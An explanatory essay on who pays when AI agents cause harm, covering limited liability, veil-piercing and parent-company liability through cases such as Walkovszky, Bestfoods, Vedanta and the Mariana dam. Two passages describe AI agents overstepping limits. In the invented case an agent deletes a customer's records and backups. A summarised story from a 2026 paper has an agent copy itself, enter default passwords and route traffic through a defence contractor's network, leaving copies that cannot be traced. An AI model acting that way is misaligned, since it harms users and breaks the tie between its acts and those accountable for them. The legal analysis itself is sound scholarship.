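# Holding AI developers accountable when systems are split across copies, subsidiaries and firms

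## What has to be traced when an AI system causes harm?

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system injures someone or destroys something of value. The system owns nothing, and the law does not currently treat it as a legal person that a victim could sue, so the claim has to be against a human or a company. Often several companies contributed to the system, some of them belong to larger corporate groups, and the underlying model was running in many copies when the harm occurred.

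### Four roles

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or placing orders. The developer trains the underlying model. A fine-tuner trains that model further for its own purpose. A host runs the model on its computers and sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The operator is the firm or person that puts the agent to work. Terms for these roles vary. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the firm that adapts a model a "deployer". The European Union's AI Act uses that word for whoever puts the finished system to use, so its deployer is closest to the operator described here.

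*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025), a study of AI supply chains, notes that one company may fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI trains the model, builds the software around it and can see the setting in which it runs. HubSpot, a maker of business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure the agents from templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with an agent, and those customers have no way to inspect the model.

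The parties involved in an AI system know different things about its risks. Reed and colleagues observe that a developer knows its model's limitations and common failures but not how others will use it, while the user understands the use but may never hear of the failures. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that the builder may not know the model will be fine-tuned. The firm closest to the victim may also be the least able to fix the problem. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the access or skill to deal with every risk in the systems they sell.

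### An invented case

Suppose a small firm, the operator, uses an AI agent to reorganise a customer's records. The agent deletes the records and their backups, and the customer loses $40m. The operator has $0.5m in assets. It bought access to the agent's underlying model from a host that could pay the whole $40m. A fine-tuner with $3m had adapted the model for database work. The developer that trained the model has $1m, but it is a subsidiary, owned by a parent company with $5bn. Many instances of the agent, each a running copy of the model with its own instructions and context, were at work when the records were deleted.

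This example also assumes that the destroyed records count as damaged property, since many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The operator, the fine-tuner and the developer have $4.5m between them. The customer therefore bears at least $35.5m of the loss unless it can make the host or the parent pay.

### Whose assets, whose fault, whose act

The developer and its parent are parts of one business under one owner, but each is a separate legal person. Each can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, separately from its shareholders. Every subsidiary in a group has this status. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes the result as a liability firewall. A customer who wins a judgment against the developer can collect the developer's $1m. To collect more,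 the customer must persuade a court that the parent's money can also be used to pay the judgment. This dispute is about whose assets must pay for the harm, and it arises even when everyone agrees on who did what.

The developer, the fine-tuner, the host and the operator have no common owner and are linked only by contracts. The host's wealth is irrelevant unless the host is legally liable for something it did itself, so the dispute here is about fault. The operator may have let the agent delete files without human approval, the fine-tuner may have trained away the model's habit of asking first, or the developer may have known of the danger and kept quiet. More than one of these can be true, and how the firms would then divide the $40m is a separate matter. An investigator who looks at one firm at a time may be unable to find the error at all. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*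 (2026) argues that harm from agents arises over long sequences of steps spread across developers, platforms and deployers, and that auditing the components separately cannot reconstruct those sequences.

Copies make it harder to trace a harmful act to the human or company responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI comes to his door, because somewhere in the process an AI had entered default passwords and routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to having launched the copy that approved the routing. The paper uses "thin identity"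 to mean a link from an AI's action to the human or company responsible for it, and in the story that link is broken. It compares making copies to a businessman's use of subsidiaries of subsidiaries, except that a new copy is far easier to make than a new company.

If the operator launched every instance in the hypothetical case, the customer can tell whom to sue first without knowing which instance issued the deletion command. Identifying the instance, which is difficult in itself, becomes decisive when different firms launched different copies or gave them different instructions.

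Defendants escape liability when they cannot pay or when nobody can find them. Economists long used the same terms for both problems, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. The distinction matters in practice because a perfect log of every instance would not increase the operator's $0.5m, and a victim who cannot show whose agent did the damage cannot collect from the parent's $5bn.

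### Limited liability and the two main claims

Limited liability protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. Under this rule, a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the example of someone who pays $100 for shares and risks only that $100. Partners in a traditional partnership, by contrast, are personally liable for its debts (Gindis and Petrin, 2020, *Economic Analysis of Corporate Law*).

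Easterbrook and Fischel give six reasons for limited liability. Shareholders with little at stake in any one firm can spend less on watching its managers. They also need not watch each other, whereas without limited liability a rich shareholder would worry about being the only one able to pay the firm's creditors. Shares have the same value to every buyer, so they trade freely, and a buyer can take over a badly run firm and replace its managers. A single market price can then reflect information about the firm's prospects. Investors can spread their money over many firms without risking their whole wealth in each. And managers can undertake risky projects that are worth more than they cost, because one failure will not ruin the firm's investors.

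Most of these reasons concern scattered investors who let others run the firm. They are much weaker for a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary and chooses its directors.

The rule also treats creditors unequally. A bank that lends to a thinly funded company can charge more interest or ask the owner for a guarantee. A stranger whom the company injures has no chance to bargain beforehand, as Easterbrook and Fischel concede. The customer in the invented case falls between the two, because it could have asked the operator it hired for proof of insurance but never dealt with the fine-tuner or the developer.

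Lawsuits over such harm usually rest on negligence or on product liability. For negligence the victim must show:

- that the defendant owed the victim a duty to take reasonable care;
- that the defendant fell short of that care;
- that this failure caused the harm, and that harm of this sort was a foreseeable result;
- that the victim suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

A product liability claim concerns the product sold. The victim must show that the defendant supplied the product in the course of business, that it was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused injury or property damage. The defect may be a manufacturing error in one item, a flaw in the design of every item, or a missing warning. Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, although Petrin (2026) notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*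 that foreseeability still plays a part in assessing whether a product is defective.

A company can act only through people, so courts have traditionally looked for a human wrong and attributed it to the company. Petrin writes that in Canada and the United Kingdom this is the only route to corporate liability outside contract, apart from strict liability. The method is harder to apply to AI, because an agent may do damage that no employee intended or could have foreseen. However, he expects cases with no responsible company to be rare, since investigators can generally trace the harm to some failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. If he is right, the harder problem for the customer will often be that the defendant can't afford to pay damages.

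### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages it may owe. This can leave victims unpaid. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that it also gives the party too little reason to prevent harm before an accident happens. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

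Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the $40m loss, so the expected harm is $400,000 a year. A precaution costing $100,000 a year, such as backups the agent can't reach, would remove the danger. Society would gain $300,000 a year if somebody bought it. But the operator can lose at most $0.5m, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it will not buy the precaution.

In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that care, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A strictly liable, risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. In the invented case, the precaution pays for itself for the firm only if 1% of its assets exceeds $100,000, so it needs assets above $10m. The table applies this to each company in turn, on the assumption that it alone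 owes the whole loss and has no insurance.

| Company | Most it can lose | Expected yearly cost of liability | Worth paying $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $0.5m | $5,000 | No |
| Developer, without its parent | $1m | $10,000 | No |
| Fine-tuner | $3m | $30,000 | No |
| Host | $40m | $400,000 | Yes |
| Developer's parent | $40m | $400,000 | Yes |

As Shavell notes, making a richer company liable reduces the risk only to the extent that it can control what the poorer one does. A parent company can order its subsidiary to test the model, but a hosting company may have no practical way to see that an operator has given an agent permission to delete backups.

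The operator also has a reason to take on work it ought to refuse. If the unprotected service earns it $50,000 a year, the operator comes out $45,000 ahead, even though the service costs society far more than it brings in. The operator will not choose to insure either, because full cover at a fair price would cost $400,000 a year, and $395,000 of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others.

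A negligence rule reduces the problem somewhat, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the $100,000 precaution in the example only halved the risk, to 0.5%, it would still be worth buying, since it would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. A strictly liable firm with $15m would save only $75,000 in expected payments, so it would decline. Under negligence, the same firm would avoid its entire expected liability of $150,000, so it would buy the precaution. The operator, with $0.5m, would decline under either rule.

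Companies do appear to structure themselves with this in mind. Hansmann and Kraakman reported in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that tobacco and hazardous-waste firms had put dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries and had publicly acknowledged the purpose. The best measurement of the effect on safety is in Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), which studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. They compared subsidiaries affected by the decision with others, before and after it. Stronger protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. Production had not grown to match, so the likely cause was lower spending on pollution controls. The study that the Strategic Management Society describes found 39% higher emissions for each added corporate layer,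 but that is a correlation, and companies with dirtier plants may be more likely to add layers.

Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. That is a fair question for anyone who claims that unpaid judgments are common, but it has less force against Akey and Appel, whose finding concerns pollution that may never lead to a lawsuit. Easterbrook and Fischel also think critics exaggerate the danger. They argue that lenders and trading partners charge uninsured firms more, which gives companies a reason to insure for more than they own. In Shavell's model there is no such pressure, and a firm indifferent to risk buys no insurance. Which account fits a small AI operator depends largely on whether its customers ask about insurance before handing over their records.

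## When do courts make owners pay for their company's debts?

Courts sometimes make a company's owner pay its debts despite limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Victims may seek this when their damages exceed the company's money and insurance. In a corporate group the owner is the parent company, so the customer in the invented case might be able to collect from the parent's $5bn, not just the developer's $1m. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, with almost no guidance from statutes.

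### The usual American test

Before a court can pierce the corporate veil and make an owner liable for a company's debt, the victim must show that the company itself is liable, for instance in negligence or under a contract. Most American courts also require proof that ownership and control were so unified that the company had no real existence apart from its owner, and that it would be unjust to let the owner rely on the company's separate legal status. An unpaid judgment alone is not usually enough to show injustice. Limited liability leaves some creditors unpaid whenever a company fails, so piercing the veil for that reason would in effect abolish it.

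Judges work through a list of facts to decide whether a case meets this test. The lists differ from court to court, but Hodge and Sachs (2008), in *Piercing the Mist*, tracked the facts that American judges mention most:

- thin capital, where the company began with too little money for its business or later ran short;
- mixed or siphoned funds, where the owner treats the company's money as the owner's own;
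- ignored formalities, such as missing board meetings and missing records;
- domination, where the company takes no decisions independently of its owner;
- misrepresentation, where someone misled the creditor about the company's finances or about who would pay;
- overlap of directors, staff, offices or business activities.

Judges decide how much weight to give each of these factors. Control alone counts for little within a corporate group, because any parent that owns all of a subsidiary can choose its directors, and many parents share offices and staff with their subsidiaries.

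### Walkovszky v. Carlton

Thin capital was the main issue in the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi had run down and severely injured John Walkovszky four years earlier. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which had only two cabs. According to the complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies that operated as one business, with shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Each cab apparently carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally. Carlton asked the court to dismiss the claim against him before trial, so the judges had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would make him liable.

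The judges held, by five votes to two, that the allegations would not make the owner personally liable. Judge Fuld started from the rule that people may incorporate a business specifically to escape personal liability. He accepted that courts could pierce the veil "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity". To decide when they should, he turned to agency law, which makes an employer liable for what an employee does on the job. An owner who uses control of a company to further his own business, rather than the company's, is liable for its acts in the same way.

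Fuld then separated two claims that the complaint had combined. If the ten companies were fragments of one larger taxi business, Walkovszky could hold the other companies responsible. Fuld cited an earlier case, *Mangan*, in which the court made a company called Terminal pay for an accident. Other companies owned the cabs, but the cabs carried Terminal's name, and Terminal inspected, repaired and dispatched them. To reach Carlton's personal property, however, Walkovszky had to allege that Carlton was running the taxis in his individual capacity, for example by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Walkovszky did allege that the companies were short of capital and had mixed their assets, but he gave no details showing that Carlton was acting in his individual capacity.

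Fuld would not hold owners liable merely because their company's assets and insurance were too small to pay the victim. Thousands of New York drivers owned a single cab through a company and carried the minimum cover, and that reasoning would have made every one of them personally liable. He also did not think it was fraudulent to own many such companies if it was lawful to own one. If the $10,000 minimum was too low, he thought the legislature should raise it. He added that Walkovszky could sue to recover dividends or property wrongfully distributed to Seon's owners if he won against Seon and could not collect.

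Judge Keating, dissenting, thought Carlton had abused the corporate form because the organisers had deliberately given the companies too little capital and continually drained out their income, although a large fleet running around the clock was bound to injure people. Each company's only assets were its cabs, which were apparently mortgaged. Keating relied on *Minton v. Cavaney*, a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had substantial assets, and the court treated this as a ground for holding one of its organisers personally liable.

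Carlton argued that he had bought all the insurance the law required. Keating replied that the legislature had set the minimum so that victims could recover something from people who could afford no more, and could not have meant to protect owners whose profits would have paid for better cover. He proposed that a shareholder who takes part in running a company "vested with a public interest" should be liable if its capital could not meet the liabilities certain to arise in its ordinary business. He would have exempted owners whose companies could not afford more insurance, and those whose companies had started with enough money and lost it through competition or bad times.

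Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof firms supports Keating's position, since an owner who stands to lose only a few mortgaged cabs has little reason to pay for careful drivers. Fuld's strongest point is that a legislature should set the required amount, because it can announce a figure in advance and owners can then comply. Under Keating's rule, an owner would learn whether the company had enough capital only after an accident, from a judge who already knew how large the loss was.

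Fuld left Walkovszky free to amend his complaint, and the new version alleged that Carlton and the other owners were conducting the fleet's business in their individual capacities. Four of the five Appellate Division judges accepted the new complaint in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), while the fifth objected that the additions were vague conclusions without supporting facts. All seven judges of the New York Court of Appeals then upheld it in *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), but noted that Walkovszky would have to prove his allegations at trial.

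### The narrower English rule

English courts start from *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon had sold his boot business to a company in which he held almost all the shares, and the company failed. The House of Lords held that the company alone owed its debts.

The leading modern decision, *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), arose from a divorce in which the husband held property through companies. The UK Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil, but the wife still obtained the property because the companies held it in trust for him. Lord Sumption would allow piercing only when a person deliberately uses a company they control to evade an existing legal obligation or frustrate its enforcement.

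Lord Sumption's test is much narrower than the American one because the owner must already have an obligation when he uses the company to evade it. Carlton formed his companies before the accident, when he owed Walkovszky nothing, so he had no obligation to evade, and the amount of capital in the companies would not matter.

British courts have nevertheless pierced the veil about as often as courts in some American samples. In *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, Dignam and Oh (2018) examined 213 UK cases from 1885 to 2014 and found that courts disregarded the company's separate existence in 36% of them. Government agencies succeeded in 56% of their attempts, compared with 31% for both companies and individuals. The British rules could still be less generous to claimants than the American ones, because the claims that reached judgment may have been unusually strong. *Salomon* probably discouraged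 many people from suing, and in Britain the loser usually pays both sides' legal fees. Almost all of the cases also predate *Prest*.

### How often courts pierce

Robert Thompson published the first large count of veil-piercing cases in 1991. He covered about 1,600 American decisions from before 1986 and found that courts had pierced the corporate veil, making owners pay, in 40% of them. Hodge and Sachs applied his method to the following decade. They took every sixth result from a search of the Westlaw legal database, which left 228 cases that had decided whether to pierce. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh 2010) has the largest sample, with 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006. *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (Matheson 2009) covers only claims against parent companies.

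| Study | Cases | Pierced, all cases | Pierced, where the defendant was a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | About 1,600, US, before 1986 | 40% | 37% of 637 |
| Hodge and Sachs | 228, US, 1986–1995 | 36% | 24% of 80; parents alone, 17% of 47 |
| Oh | 2,908, US, 1658–2006 | 49% | 41% of 889 |
| Matheson | 360, US, parents and subsidiaries only | – | 21% |
| Dignam and Oh | 213, UK, 1885–2014 | 36% | 30% of 64 |

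Neither Thompson nor Hodge and Sachs found a case in which a court pierced the veil of a publicly traded company, and Dignam and Oh found none for a listed company. So although a court might hold a developer's parent company liable for the developer's debts, the parent's own shareholders are almost certainly safe if its shares trade on a stock exchange.

Courts hold individual owners liable more often than corporate ones. In Hodge and Sachs's sample, courts pierced in 44% of the cases against individuals. Dignam and Oh call the pattern puzzling, because scholars generally think that limited liability is harder to justify for a parent company than for a person. They suggest that companies can spend more on their defence and that an individual in control is easier to identify. Corporate groups also employ accountants and lawyers to keep their subsidiaries' affairs separate, which a small business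 owner may neglect. This pattern is bad for victims, because the owner of the small operator in the invented case probably faces a greater risk of liability than the developer's parent, and has far less money to pay them.

A change over time is a plausible explanation for the gap between Thompson's 37% and Matheson's 21%, since Hodge and Sachs found a rate of only 17% for parents in 1986–1995. Thompson's inclusion of claims against sister companies and subsidiaries is a less plausible one, because his rate for parents alone was also 37%. However, Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, combined the later studies with new data and found no significant downward trend in piercing as a whole, so any decline would have to be particular to corporate groups. Better legal planning could have caused such a decline, and Dignam and Oh cite Matheson in suggesting that judges are reluctant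 to set aside a well-planned group structure. Oh's 41% does not fit this account easily, though his sample includes much older cases. Differences in how each researcher searched for and classified cases could also explain part of the gap.

### What the rates leave out

These percentages cover only cases that judges decided and databases recorded, so they do not measure a victim's chance of being paid. *Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) instead used court files to follow 690 federal cases, filed between 2000 and 2005, in which a party had asked to pierce the veil. About two-thirds settled, and a search for decisions would miss nearly all of those. An earlier study it cites found that federal trial judges wrote opinions for only about 3% of their orders.

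Suppose 100 victims sue parent companies. Forty have strong evidence, and the parents settle with them. Another forty have almost no evidence and drop their claims. The remaining twenty go to judgment, and five win. The published success rate would be 25%, although 45 of the 100 victims received money. If parents instead fought the strong claims and settled the weak ones for small sums, the published rate would make victims look more successful than they were.

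Written opinions also leave out interim victories. A victim who defeats a motion to dismiss, as Walkovszky did in 1968, or gets access to the owner's financial records gains considerable bargaining power even if no court ever pierces the veil. Boyd and Hoffman, who count these as successes, found that firms with few employees were more likely to lose such motions than firms with many. This is consistent with the evidence that individual owners are more exposed than parent companies.

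The result also depends on what counts as one case. Charles Mitchell's 1999 study of 290 English cases reported a rate of 47%, while Dignam and Oh found 36% for the UK. Mitchell counted the ruling at every level of court separately, so a dispute that reached the highest court could appear three times. Dignam and Oh counted only the last relevant ruling.

### Contract and tort

Thompson found that courts pierced in 42% of his 779 contract cases but in only 31% of his 226 tort cases, which involve civil wrongs such as negligence. Economists would expect courts to pierce more readily for tort victims, because people who made a contract with the company could have bargained for protection.

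Contract claims may succeed more often than tort claims partly because of deception. People who make a contract with a company may rely on what it tells them about its finances, whereas a pedestrian hears nothing from a taxi company before the accident. But contract claims also did better in Thompson's data when he looked only at cases without misrepresentation. Tort claims may also do worse because they more often involve corporate owners, whom courts treat more leniently. Companies were the defendants in 73% of Thompson's tort cases. Applying his overall piercing rates for companies and individuals to that mix gives a rate of about 39% for tort cases, so the mix accounts for only a small part of the difference.

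Cases also don't divide neatly into contract and tort. Boyd and Hoffman point out that plaintiffs commonly plead several kinds of claim at once, and that a dispute becomes a "contract case" or a "tort case" only after some of those claims have dropped out. If tort claims with good evidence settle more often than similar contract claims, judges will be left with weaker tort claims. Nobody has the settlement data needed to test this.

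Thompson's result may not hold outside his sample. Hodge and Sachs found that courts pierced the veil in 36% of tort cases and 31% of contract cases, but they had only 28 tort cases, and the order would have reversed if two of those had gone the other way. Oh, using a much larger sample, also found more piercing in tort than in contract, and the most in fraud claims. In Britain, Mitchell found more piercing in contract cases, but Dignam and Oh later found more in tort cases. On balance, the later evidence favours the economists' expectation that courts pierce more often in tort.

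The customer in the invented case would gain little from this. In Hodge and Sachs's sample, tort plaintiffs succeeded in 8 of 14 cases against individual owners but only 2 of 12 against corporate owners. These numbers are very small, but the larger samples show the same pattern.

### Whether the doctrine is arbitrary

Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that veil-piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, made a similar complaint in 1926, when he wrote that the subject was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". Franklin Gevurtz, a law professor whom Hodge and Sachs cite among the critics, wrote in 1997 that courts work from a "template" of factors taken from earlier cases.

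In Hodge and Sachs's sample, courts pierced in all 21 cases where they found misrepresentation, in 42 of 47 where they found mixed or siphoned funds and in 33 of 37 where they found thin capital. These rates partly measure how judges justify their decisions, rather than how reliable the factors are, because a judge who has decided to pierce will naturally list the facts that support doing so. This is clearest with the phrase "alter ego", which means that the company was merely its owner's other self. Courts pierced in 39 of the 40 cases where they applied that label, and in none of the 57 where they rejected it. The label is another way of stating the conclusion, so a company's lawyers can't use it to predict what a court will decide.

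Elvin Latty in 1936 and Adolf Berle in 1947 thought that courts generally decided piercing cases correctly but explained them badly, and Hodge and Sachs report that later commentators have tended to agree. Even Easterbrook and Fischel argued that economic logic could account for many of the decisions. The figures on misrepresentation give this view some support, since whether someone lied to a creditor is a question of fact that a court can investigate separately from the decision to pierce. An owner who deceives creditors can expect to pay, but the outcome is much harder to predict when the main complaint is that the company had too little money, as the split in *Walkovszky* suggests.

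Some companies have apparently acted on such predictions. Boyd and Hoffman describe a study of 266,531 privately held corporations in which Jens Dammann and Matthias Schündeln found that larger companies avoided incorporating in states that Thompson had identified as more willing to pierce the corporate veil. Other explanations are possible, but if the companies were responding to his ranking, even an imprecise doctrine affects how owners arrange their businesses.

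### The developer and its parent

Suppose the customer in the invented case has proved the developer liable and now asks an American court to pierce the corporate veil, which would make the parent liable for the developer's debt.

The group's structure would not be enough to make the parent liable. The parent owns all of the developer's shares, chooses its directors and perhaps lends it office space, but so do many parents that courts don't hold liable. A better argument is that the developer has only $1m, far less than the losses its model could cause. Under Fuld's approach, that argument would still fail by itself. It also gets little support from Hodge and Sachs's sample, in which courts pierced the veil to reach a parent or a subsidiary in 11 cases but cited thin capital in only one of them.

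Keating's approach would give the customer a better chance. If 500 customers each independently face a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophic deletion, the chance of at least one such loss within a year is above 99%. So although the risk to one customer might seem too remote to count as a liability certain to arise in ordinary business, a developer that licenses a model to hundreds of firms would resemble the owner of a taxi fleet more than the owner of a single cab. The customer would still have to show that the developer could have afforded more insurance, and that licensing AI models, like running taxis, is a business "vested with a public interest".

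The best evidence for piercing would be in the bank records. Suppose the developer earns $30m a year in licence fees, and the parent takes the money whenever it needs cash, with no loan agreement or board approval, and pays the developer's bills from the same account. That is close to the conduct Fuld said would justify personal liability. The case for piercing is far weaker if the developer instead pays out the same money as properly approved dividends, at times when it can meet all its known debts, even though it still ends up with $1m and the customer is still unpaid. If some of the dividends turned out to be unlawful, a creditor might recover those sums without piercing. The two versions differ mostly in their paperwork, and the developer has the same incentive to test its model in both.

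A false assurance from the parent that it stood behind the developer's debts would also be powerful evidence. The customer would have trouble using it, because the customer never dealt with the developer and probably never heard the assurance. A fine-tuner or host that relied on the assurance when licensing the model would have a stronger claim for its own losses.

An English court would probably not make the parent pay on any of these facts except perhaps the false assurance, which could support a separate claim for misrepresentation. The parent owed the customer nothing when it set up the developer. The result would be different if the customer had already won a judgment against the parent and the parent had then moved its assets into a new company to avoid paying.

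Piercing the developer's corporate veil would not make the host pay, however strong the evidence, because the doctrine makes only those who own or control a company liable for its debts.

The customer might do better with the *Mangan* argument. The parent's engineers might train and test the model, and the parent might put its name on the product and decide who gets access, while the developer does little more than sign the licences. The parent would then be in much the same position as Terminal, which dispatched and repaired taxis that other companies owned. Holding the larger business responsible would have given Walkovszky only more companies like Seon to claim against, because Carlton was not part of that business. The developer's owner is a company and would be part of the larger business, so the same argument could reach the $5bn. But the argument depends on what the parent did in running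 the business, and courts often deal with that under separate rules on direct parent liability and enterprise liability.

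## When does a parent company or a whole group answer for one subsidiary?

Limited liability does not protect a parent company from claims over its own conduct. If the parent's engineers told the developer to skip a safety test, the customer in the invented case could sue the parent for that instruction without a court having to pierce the corporate veil. Lawyers call this direct parent liability. Under the broader doctrine of enterprise liability, a court treats several companies that run one business as a single responsible unit, so the victim of one company may collect from another that did nothing wrong.

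### Bestfoods: who ran the plant?

The leading American decision on direct liability is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court ruling. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant was already polluting the soil and groundwater, and continued to do so. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972. After a later owner went bankrupt in 1977, state officials found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste on the site. In 1989 the federal government sued CPC and others to recover part of the clean-up cost, which would run well into the tens of millions of dollars.

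The federal statute CERCLA makes anyone who "operates" a polluting facility liable for cleaning it up. The trial judge held the parent company, CPC, liable as an operator, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled senior posts with its own officials. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Control over the subsidiary can support piercing the corporate veil, but that also requires some abuse of the corporate form. To be directly liable, the parent must have run the facility itself, by managing or directing work connected with the pollution, such as waste disposal or environmental compliance.

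Justice Souter, who wrote the opinion, then distinguished running a plant from supervising an investment. A parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. Its directors may also sit on the subsidiary's board. Courts presume that these directors "change hats" and act for the subsidiary when they do its business, but the presumption weakens if they do something that plainly hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent.

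The case against CPC survived because of evidence about one employee, G.R.D. Williams. He was CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs and held no post at the subsidiary, so whatever he did at the plant he did for CPC. The trial judge had found that he "issued directives" about how to answer regulators, and the Supreme Court thought this might make CPC an operator. But the parties disagreed about how much Williams had done, and the court sent the case back without deciding. The opinion therefore provides a test but no example of a parent held liable under it.

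Good paperwork defeats many veil-piercing claims, but it is no defence when the parent is sued as an operator. The opinion quotes a scholar's example of a parent that observes every formality and funds its subsidiary properly, yet supervises the subsidiary's hazardous waste every day. A court would have no ground to pierce the veil, but the parent would still be liable as an operator.

The customer in the invented case would sue for negligence, not under CERCLA, and would have to show that the parent owed it a duty of care. Many American courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law. Under that section, someone who takes on a task for another party must use reasonable care if the task protects third parties. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over a duty the other party already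 owed to the victim, or if the harm happened because someone relied on them. A parent that took over the developer's safety testing could owe such a duty.

A parent may also be liable for how it controls a subsidiary's budget. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed cost-cutting that the parent had imposed on the subsidiary running the refinery. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent may be liable if it dictates a budget strategy and carries it out through its own specific directions, in disregard of the subsidiary's interests, but that a tight budget alone does not make it liable.

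### Vedanta and Okpabi

English claimants also rely on negligence law. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal made a parent company pay a man who had developed asbestosis from working for its subsidiary, which no longer existed. The parent knew more about the danger than the subsidiary, and the judges held that the parent had assumed responsibility for the workers' safety.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers alleged that a nearby copper mine had polluted their surroundings. They sued both the local subsidiary that ran the mine and Vedanta, its UK parent. Bradshaw points out that Vedanta itself employed only 19 people, eight of them directors, in a group with 82,000 employees.

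The UK Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to intervene in its operations but no duty to do so. Whether the parent owes a duty depends on how far, and in what way, it used that opportunity to control, supervise or advise the management of the relevant operations (judgment quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*). Vedanta had published group-wide environmental standards and described how it provided training on them, monitored compliance and enforced them. The judges found this enough to make the villagers' case arguable. They added that a parent may also owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries in this way but fails to do so.

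*Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021) arose from oil pollution that Nigerian communities blamed on Shell's local subsidiary. Their lawyers described four ways in which a parent might come to owe a duty:

- it takes over the management of the harmful activity, or shares in it;
- it gives the subsidiary bad advice, or issues a flawed safety policy that the subsidiary follows as a matter of course;
- it issues a safety policy and takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow it;
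- it publicly claims a particular degree of control over the subsidiary.

According to ESCR-Net's summary of *Okpabi and others v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another*, the Supreme Court found a real issue to try on shared management and on enforcement of safety policies, and did not rule on the other two. It also held that the list is not exhaustive and that no special test applies to parent companies. The law firm Ashurst reports that the evidence included Shell's group-wide control frameworks, employees' statements about daily operations, and public representations of the kind found in sustainability reports.

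Both rulings dealt with whether the English courts could hear the claims, so neither found a parent liable, as Brick Court Chambers' *From Vedanta to Mariana* (2026) stresses. Vedanta settled in December 2020 without admitting liability. In *Parent company liability for overseas environmental and human harm*, Simmons & Simmons expects *Okpabi* to reach trial in 2027.

### The Mariana dam

The first of these large overseas claims to produce a finding of liability came from Brazil. On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam, near the city of Mariana, collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied mining waste. The flow killed 19 people, destroyed a village and polluted the Doce river all the way to the Atlantic. Samarco owned and ran the dam. Two mining groups, Vale and BHP, each owned half of Samarco, BHP through a subsidiary called BHP Brasil. More than 600,000 claimants sued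 the BHP group's two parent companies in England, where one of the companies was listed on the stock market.

In the High Court's *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice O'Farrell held BHP liable on 14 November, ten years after the collapse. She applied Brazilian law, as both sides had agreed. Brazil's environmental statute imposes strict liability on any "polluter", which includes anyone indirectly responsible for a polluting activity. She held that BHP was a polluter and that it was also liable for fault under the Civil Code. The claimants lost their further argument that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder. The High Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2026), a later ruling on costs, explains that Brazilian company law gave them no independent claim on that ground.

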